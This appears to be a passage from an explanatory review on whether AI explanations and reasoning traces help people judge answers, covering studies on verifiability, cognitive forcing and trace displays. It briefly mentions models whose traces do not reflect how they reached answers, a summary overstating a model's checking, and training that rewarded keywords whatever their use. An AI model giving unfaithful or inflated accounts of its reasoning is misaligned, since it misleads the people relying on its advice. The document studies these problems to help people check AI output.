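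In 2022, the philosophers Mario Günther and Atoosa Kasirzadeh defended asking for more transparency from machines than from people. Like Zerilli and colleagues, they accept that there is reason to make important decisions as transparent as is feasible without undue burden. Engineers can often inspect and change an algorithm more easily than anyone can a brain, and they are responsible for what they design. Günther and Kasirzadeh's example is Lion Air Flight 610, a Boeing 737 Max that crashed and killed 189 people after a faulty sensor gave a false reading of the plane's angle and an automatic system pushed the nose down. To prevent another crash, engineers needed to know that the design relied heavily on a single sensor. An explanation that the system "believed" the plane was climbing would be true in a sense, but it would leave this out.

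They also argue that some systems have no reasons that anyone could put into words. A program might decide that a photograph shows a dog because of a quantity such as

*x*₁⁷ × (1/*x*₂³) × *x*₄ × ∛*x*₅

where each *x* is the colour of one pixel. No ordinary belief about dogs corresponds to this quantity, so Günther and Kasirzadeh say that such decisions need explanations at the level of design.

The crash shows what investigators need, but a rejected loan applicant has different questions. Knowing how many layers a neural network has would not tell her what to change before reapplying. She needs a reason she can understand, provided it is the one that mattered in the decision.

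Chatbots have made such reasons easy to get, so the harder problem now is whether the reasons match the system's behaviour. In a later article, Zerilli says an explanation giving reasons will often be enough if it matches what the system does, though some cases require a deeper one. Peters quotes Zerilli's proposal that these explanations should predict a system's decisions at least as accurately as people's explanations predict their own. This would hold people and models to the same standard, but many models might fail it. For example, Claude's explanation that it adds 36 and 59 by the method taught in school might not predict which sums it gets wrong.

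Human decisions also come with safeguards that a comparison of just the person and the program leaves out. Peters describes an objection by Maclure that legal norms and other social checks can make up for an individual's limitations. A judge may not know why she distrusted a witness, but an appeal court can still review her decision. An organisation that replaces her with software would have to provide similar checks or hold the software's explanations to a higher standard.

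It may also be easier to test a program's stated reasons than a person's. A bank could run the same loan application through its program a thousand times, changing only the applicant's postcode, to see whether the stated reason holds up. It couldn't do that with a loan officer, who would soon recognise the application.

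## What ways of presenting reasoning help trust follow accuracy?

A bank can test the reasons its program gives, but someone reading a chatbot's answer usually has only the text. Researchers have tried laying out that text so that mistakes are easier to see, and getting people to think before they read it. Much of this work draws on two ideas about when explanations help that predate o1 and other reasoning models.

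### Explanations that let people check the answer

*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) argues that an explanation improves people's decisions only to the extent that it helps them check whether the answer is correct. For example, if a program's answer is that a maze has a solution, and it also draws the path, anyone can check whether the path crosses a wall, which is much quicker than solving the maze.

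The same kind of explanation can let readers check an answer in one task but not in another. In one of Fok and Weld's examples, a program answers that Einstein was born in Ulm and highlights the sentence about his birth in a trusted source, so the reader can be confident in the answer. In another, a program wrongly classifies a film review as positive and highlights the reviewer's praise for the special effects. The praise is real, but the reviewer ends by calling the film terrible, so a reader has to go through the whole review to find the mistake.

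If people can verify an answer, even a poor adviser can help them. Suppose someone solves 80% of problems alone and an AI system solves 10%. If she can always tell when the system is right, she can accept those answers and solve the rest herself, for an accuracy of 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.8 = 82%. Fok and Weld call this complementary performance, meaning that a person and an AI system do better together than either does alone.

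Verification can also be partial. A path that crosses a wall doesn't prove that the maze has no solution. To judge which of three exits is nearest, the reader would need to see the shortest path to each, so a path to just one is little help. An argument for one answer is similarly of little help when the reader is choosing between several.

Fok and Weld list 29 tasks from earlier studies. They judged that the explanations allowed verification in five, and all five showed complementary performance. Only three of the other 24 did, and in those three, people achieved it even without explanations. The pattern is striking, but Fok and Weld classified studies whose results were already known, and some cases are debatable. For example, two tasks involved multiple-choice questions about long texts, with written arguments for the answers, but Fok and Weld counted only the one with interactive explanations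 as verifiable.

They also think verifiability matters more than faithfulness for a single decision. The doctor's explanation about kidneys did not reflect how he chose paracetamol, but his patient could still look up what he said about them.

### When checking is worth the effort

People who could check an answer may not bother. In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022) argue that people weigh the effort of checking against what they expect to gain from it.

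Suppose a decorator asks a chatbot to price a job. There is a 10% chance that the price is wrong, and a wrong price would cost her £40, so a check that caught every mistake would save her £4 on average. Working out the price again would take 20 minutes, which she values at £6, so she accepts the chatbot's price unchecked. If the chatbot lists its measurements and sums, she can check them in five minutes, which she values at £1.50, and checking becomes worthwhile.

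In general, checking pays if

*p* × *d* × *L* > *c*

where *p* is the chance that the answer is wrong, *d* is the chance that a check would reveal this, *L* is the loss from a mistake and *c* is the cost of checking. If the chatbot's steps are so persuasive that the decorator would catch only a quarter of its mistakes, checking saves her £1 on average and isn't worth £1.50. If the chatbot improves until only 2% of its prices are wrong, even a perfect check saves only 80p. She would then be sensible to stop checking, though she would miss every mistake that remained. Fok and Weld similarly think it reasonable to rely on a system that is nearly always right, even on the rare occasion when it turns out to be wrong.

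Vasconcelos and colleagues tested their account on 731 people in five studies. Participants had to find which of four exits led out of a maze. A simulated AI system recommended an exit and was right 80% of the time. In the first study, half of the 340 participants also saw the system's path highlighted. When the recommendation was wrong, that path went through a wall.

In the largest mazes, people who saw the path accepted fewer wrong recommendations. They also gave more correct answers overall, so they weren't just rejecting more advice of every kind. In the small and medium mazes, the path made no clear difference. The researchers attribute this to the path saving little effort when a maze is easy to solve.

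The format of the explanation mattered too. When the researchers wrote the path in words ("left, up, right"), people accepted wrong recommendations about as often as people who saw no path. In a small additional test, the path turned blue after crossing a wall, and the 15 people who saw this version never accepted a wrong exit. People also accepted fewer wrong recommendations when a correct answer earned them 50 cents instead of one cent. In the last study, people valued explanations more when they were easier to use.

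The result for written paths is discouraging for reasoning traces, which are also text, though it may apply less to them because an argument is easier to put into words than a maze. A more important difference is that every wrong recommendation in these studies had a visible fault, whereas a chatbot's wrong answer about a medicine may rest on a false claim that looks just like a true one.

### Deciding before seeing the advice

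Designers can also make people think even when the effort doesn't seem worthwhile, an approach called cognitive forcing. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca and colleagues, 2021) tested three versions. People either made their own decision before seeing the AI system's advice and explanation, waited 30 seconds for them, or had to press a button to see them. The researchers compared these versions with showing the same advice and explanation immediately.

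The 199 participants looked at photographs of meals, picked the ingredient with the most carbohydrate and chose a replacement for it. The simulated AI system was wrong on a quarter of the questions. The table shows how well participants picked the ingredient.

| | No AI | Advice shown immediately | Cognitive forcing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, all questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Correct when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
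| Followed the AI when it was wrong | – | 64% | 48% |

Cognitive forcing reduced overreliance but hardly changed the overall score, so people must have followed less of the right advice too. They followed right advice an estimated 72% of the time when they saw it immediately and about 67% with cognitive forcing. The gap between how often they followed right advice and how often they followed wrong advice therefore grew from roughly 8 percentage points to 19. These figures are approximate because they are inferred from averages that the researchers estimated separately. The wider gap had little effect on the score because the system was usually right.

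The three versions did not differ significantly, so the experiment doesn't show that deciding first works better than waiting. People found the system more complex with cognitive forcing (2.95 out of 5, compared with 2.64 without it), though they didn't find the task harder. People who enjoy demanding thinking benefited most, but they trusted and liked these versions less than the ordinary one. Buçinca and colleagues warn that users may resist such designs, and suggest reserving them for decisions they are likely to improve substantially.

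The evidence on deciding before seeing a language model's answer is less direct. In the hiring experiment, showing Gemini's reasoning raised agreement even though everyone had made a decision before seeing its recommendation. Nobody saw the recommendation first, so we can't tell whether deciding beforehand weakened the effect. In Kumar and Rothschild's experiment, people learned most from explanations when they had tried the mathematics problem first, but the experiment didn't measure how well they spotted mistakes.

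### Interactive layouts

Another approach is to make reasoning easier to check. Zhou, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Human Verification of LLM Reasoning through Interactive Explanation Interfaces*, gave students solutions to school mathematics problems in one of four formats. One was ordinary text. The other three had buttons for moving through the steps, which were shown as highlighted text, simple computer code or a diagram. The analysis covered 125 students, who each judged ten solutions and said where any error was.

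| Format | Judged correctly | Wrong step located | Seconds per solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary text | 73.5% | 66.1% | 64.7 |
| Interactive text | 80.6% | 79.3% | 59.5 |
| Interactive code | 82.5% | 80.1% | 60.1 |
| Interactive diagram | 85.6% | 85.2% | 57.9 |

The first column is hard to interpret because nine of every ten solutions contained an error. A student who called every solution wrong would have scored 90%, higher than the average for any format. A format that only made students more suspicious would have raised their scores. Because each student judged only one correct solution, the overall scores can't show whether any format helped students tell correct solutions from incorrect ones.

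The second column is better evidence, since a student can't work out which of four to seven steps is wrong from suspicion alone. The interactive formats seem to have helped students find errors without taking longer; the differences in time between formats were not statistically significant. The paper reports the same test statistic for accuracy, error location and time, which is probably a misprint for at least two of them.

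Students who used the interactive formats also tended to be more satisfied than those who read ordinary text. However, the buttons may not be the reason, because the interactive formats also added a summary of the problem and a colour for each quantity. In Lim and colleagues' experiment, where every format was static, plain steps worked best for locating errors.

Zhou and colleagues had Claude 3.7 Sonnet build the displays from solutions in which the wrong step was already labelled. A chatbot reformatting its own answer wouldn't have that label. It might correct a mistake in the display but leave the answer wrong, or it might introduce a new mistake.

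Some researchers also want people to be able to change the reasoning. Zhou and colleagues cite an overview of interactive machine learning by Teso and others, which argues that explanations work best when people can question, edit or refine them. With an editable trace, the patient could delete a line saying that she takes blood pressure tablets and have the chatbot continue from there. But models don't always rely on their traces, as Lanham's experiments showed. If the advice stayed the same, the patient wouldn't know whether the tablets were irrelevant or the model hadn't used the edited trace.

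### Maps of long traces

A raw trace can be much longer than the solutions in Zhou's experiment. *RETRACE* (Felder, Miller and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that divides DeepSeek-R1's traces into stages, such as defining the problem and checking the answer. Gemini 2.5 Pro labels and summarises the stages. Readers see them as either a set of blocks or a timeline, and can click on a stage to read the original text.

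Eighteen people each examined three traces, one as raw text and one in each kind of map. They found the maps easier to use, and all but one preferred a map to the raw text. They also tended to describe the model's strategy better with a map. When they estimated what share of a trace the model had spent on checking, the median error was 14.6 percentage points with raw text and 0.3 with a map, but the maps displayed that share.

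The maps did not help people judge whether the model's answer was right. People made 17 of 18 judgements correctly with raw text, 17 with the blocks and 16 with the timeline. The problems were too easy to reveal much of a difference. One asked how many hair clips a girl sold in two months if she sold 48 in the first and half as many in the second. The results also combine the model's right and wrong answers, so they can't show whether the maps changed how well people told the two apart. People took about as long with the maps as with the raw text.

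The summaries could themselves affect trust. In one example, about saving for a wallet, the summary describes the model as having "rigorously verified its initial answer through multiple methods", but the original text repeats the same simple sum several times. A reader who doesn't open the original has only Gemini's summary for judging how rigorous the checking was.

Developers could instead train models to write more orderly traces. In *ReFIne*, Sun, Yan and colleagues (2025) trained small models to restate the problem, list the facts and make a plan before solving it, then rate their confidence from 0 to 10. Part of the reward depended on the Brier score, which penalises confident mistakes most. The trained models mentioned hints more often than comparable models and gave more informative confidence ratings, which could help readers decide which answers to check. But another language model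 judged how readable the traces were, so the experiment doesn't show that people found them easier to follow. The training also rewarded models for including words such as "facts" and "plan", whether or not they used the facts or the plan well.

Making an explanation popular is easier than showing that it improves decisions. In *Describe or Direct?* (O'Callahan, Sitters and colleagues, 2026), 20 medical imaging students used an AI system to fix staff rosters. They trusted explanations that proposed a solution more than explanations that described the problem, but the number of failed attempts did not differ significantly.

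### What readers can do without a special display

A reader can look for a step that matters to the answer and is easy to check. The patient could look up ibuprofen and high blood pressure in the leaflet that comes with the tablets, which takes a minute or two and doesn't depend on the chatbot. If the leaflet contradicts the chatbot, she has a good reason to ask a pharmacist. If it agrees, she has confirmed one premise, but the chatbot could still be wrong about something else, such as the dose. If she knows enough to form her own view, she can write it down before reading the chatbot's.

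She can also ask for the case against the answer, preferably with a specific question. If she asks which facts about her would make paracetamol a bad choice, the chatbot might mention liver disease, which she can check against her own medical history. She couldn't do that with a general warning that medicines affect people differently.

Finally, she can treat a fluent trace as an argument for the answer, not a record of how the model reached it. She can't confirm a claim in the trace that the chatbot "carefully considered" her other medicines, so that claim shouldn't make her more willing to take its advice. She can list the medicines herself and ask a pharmacist about each one.
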